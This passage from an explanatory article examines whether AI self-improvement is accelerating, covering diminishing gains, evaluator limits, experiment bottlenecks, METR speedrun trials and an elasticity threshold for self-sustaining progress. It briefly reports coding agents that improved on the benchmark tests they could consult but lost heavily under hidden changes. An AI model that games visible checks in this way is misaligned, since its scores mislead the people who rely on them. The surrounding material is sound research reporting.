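| 1.1 | 1.84 | 4.92 | None |

Ability starts at 1 in every row. After five rounds, the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only about a fifth, though one process is slowing and the other is accelerating. Most experiments in this field cover few rounds, so they can hardly distinguish the two.

Steady gains don't prove that each improvement helps to produce the next. A company that doubles its computing budget every round may keep making steady gains without any such feedback. Estimating the effect of feedback requires holding money, people and computers constant, or at least correcting for their growth.

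### What makes later gains smaller

A fixed search space has a best member, so the gains from searching it eventually reach zero. In the DARTS search space, most architectures had similar accuracy, which left little to gain once a search had found a good one. AlphaEvolve's kernel has already achieved about a fifth of the maximum reduction in training time possible from speeding up that kernel. A language model that edits code has a far larger space to search, but its gains can still run out in practice if it keeps suggesting the same known techniques.

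The evaluator also limits self-improvement. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker can verify the result and weakest where a model judges itself. A score can also keep rising after real progress has stopped. Luo and colleagues describe a robotics benchmark in which coding agents improved on the tests they could consult but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 under hidden changes to the simulated conditions. Genewein and colleagues see evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers, because nobody has a fast and reliable way to score general ability beyond the human level.

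Letting the evaluator improve as well may help. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator only if the new one does better against a fixed set of correct answers, which still have to come from outside the self-improvement loop. In simulation, its designs for a jumping robot reached an average height of 0.365 metres over five runs, compared with 0.306 metres over five runs with frozen evaluators.

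Experiments take time, however quickly a system produces ideas. Suppose a research project spends 40% of its time on thinking and programming and 60% on waiting for training runs. An AI system that thinks and programs instantly would make the project only 1.67 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, human judgement and data among the inputs that could hold up progress in this way. The delay could be larger for bigger models, whose training runs take longer.

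Easy gains also run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Some observers think that AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. In response, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Such a robot is most useful in its first hour, and afterwards people have to climb for the remaining apples unless the robot can learn to reach higher.

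In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR calls this figure very uncertain, and two of the most active contributors told it that most of their time went into ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models continue from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 of computing each. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of about 4%, so an AI model that spends the full amount has to gain more than that to be cheaper than people. The AI models' contributions have so far been small.

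### How strong the feedback is now

The best recent estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, concerns AI development as a whole, which is the kind of loop Drexler has in mind. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

Their basic model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, rises when a model of given ability needs less computation to train. By one simple measure, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Greater efficiency raises the capabilities of AI systems, $C$, and more capable systems help to find further gains in efficiency. The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own if

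$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which efficiency improves. The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is small or even negative if ideas become harder to find. The product is the effect that runs through AI systems.

In an invented example, the first term is 0.2, 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%. The sum is 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If AI systems became twice as useful to researchers, the 1.2 would become 2.4 and the sum 1.4, so progress would accelerate. Below the threshold, progress slows but need not stop, because researchers keep working. The formula $g/(1-r)$ doesn't include a steady outside contribution like theirs, so its total has a limit.

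Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to meet the condition. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times for gains of 15%.

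They conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating on its own. But they find that the effect per point has been growing, so the condition could be met in the near future. Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and help with programming may not speed up research equally. The 15% depends on the model and on how the index measures ability. The elasticities can also change, so any acceleration may be brief.

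An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might improve quickly at speeding up training code, which is easy to score, but only slowly at work outside the laboratory. Within research, they might find small optimisations quickly but still need people to find new kinds of algorithm, which would again slow the self-improvement loop.

Anthropic's monitoring is consistent with the 9% estimate. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration, though this doesn't rule out a smaller lasting speed-up, such as 50%.

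METR, where two of the economists work, wants such estimates to forecast whether capabilities will grow faster than they have over the past five years (METR, 2026). AI companies hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.
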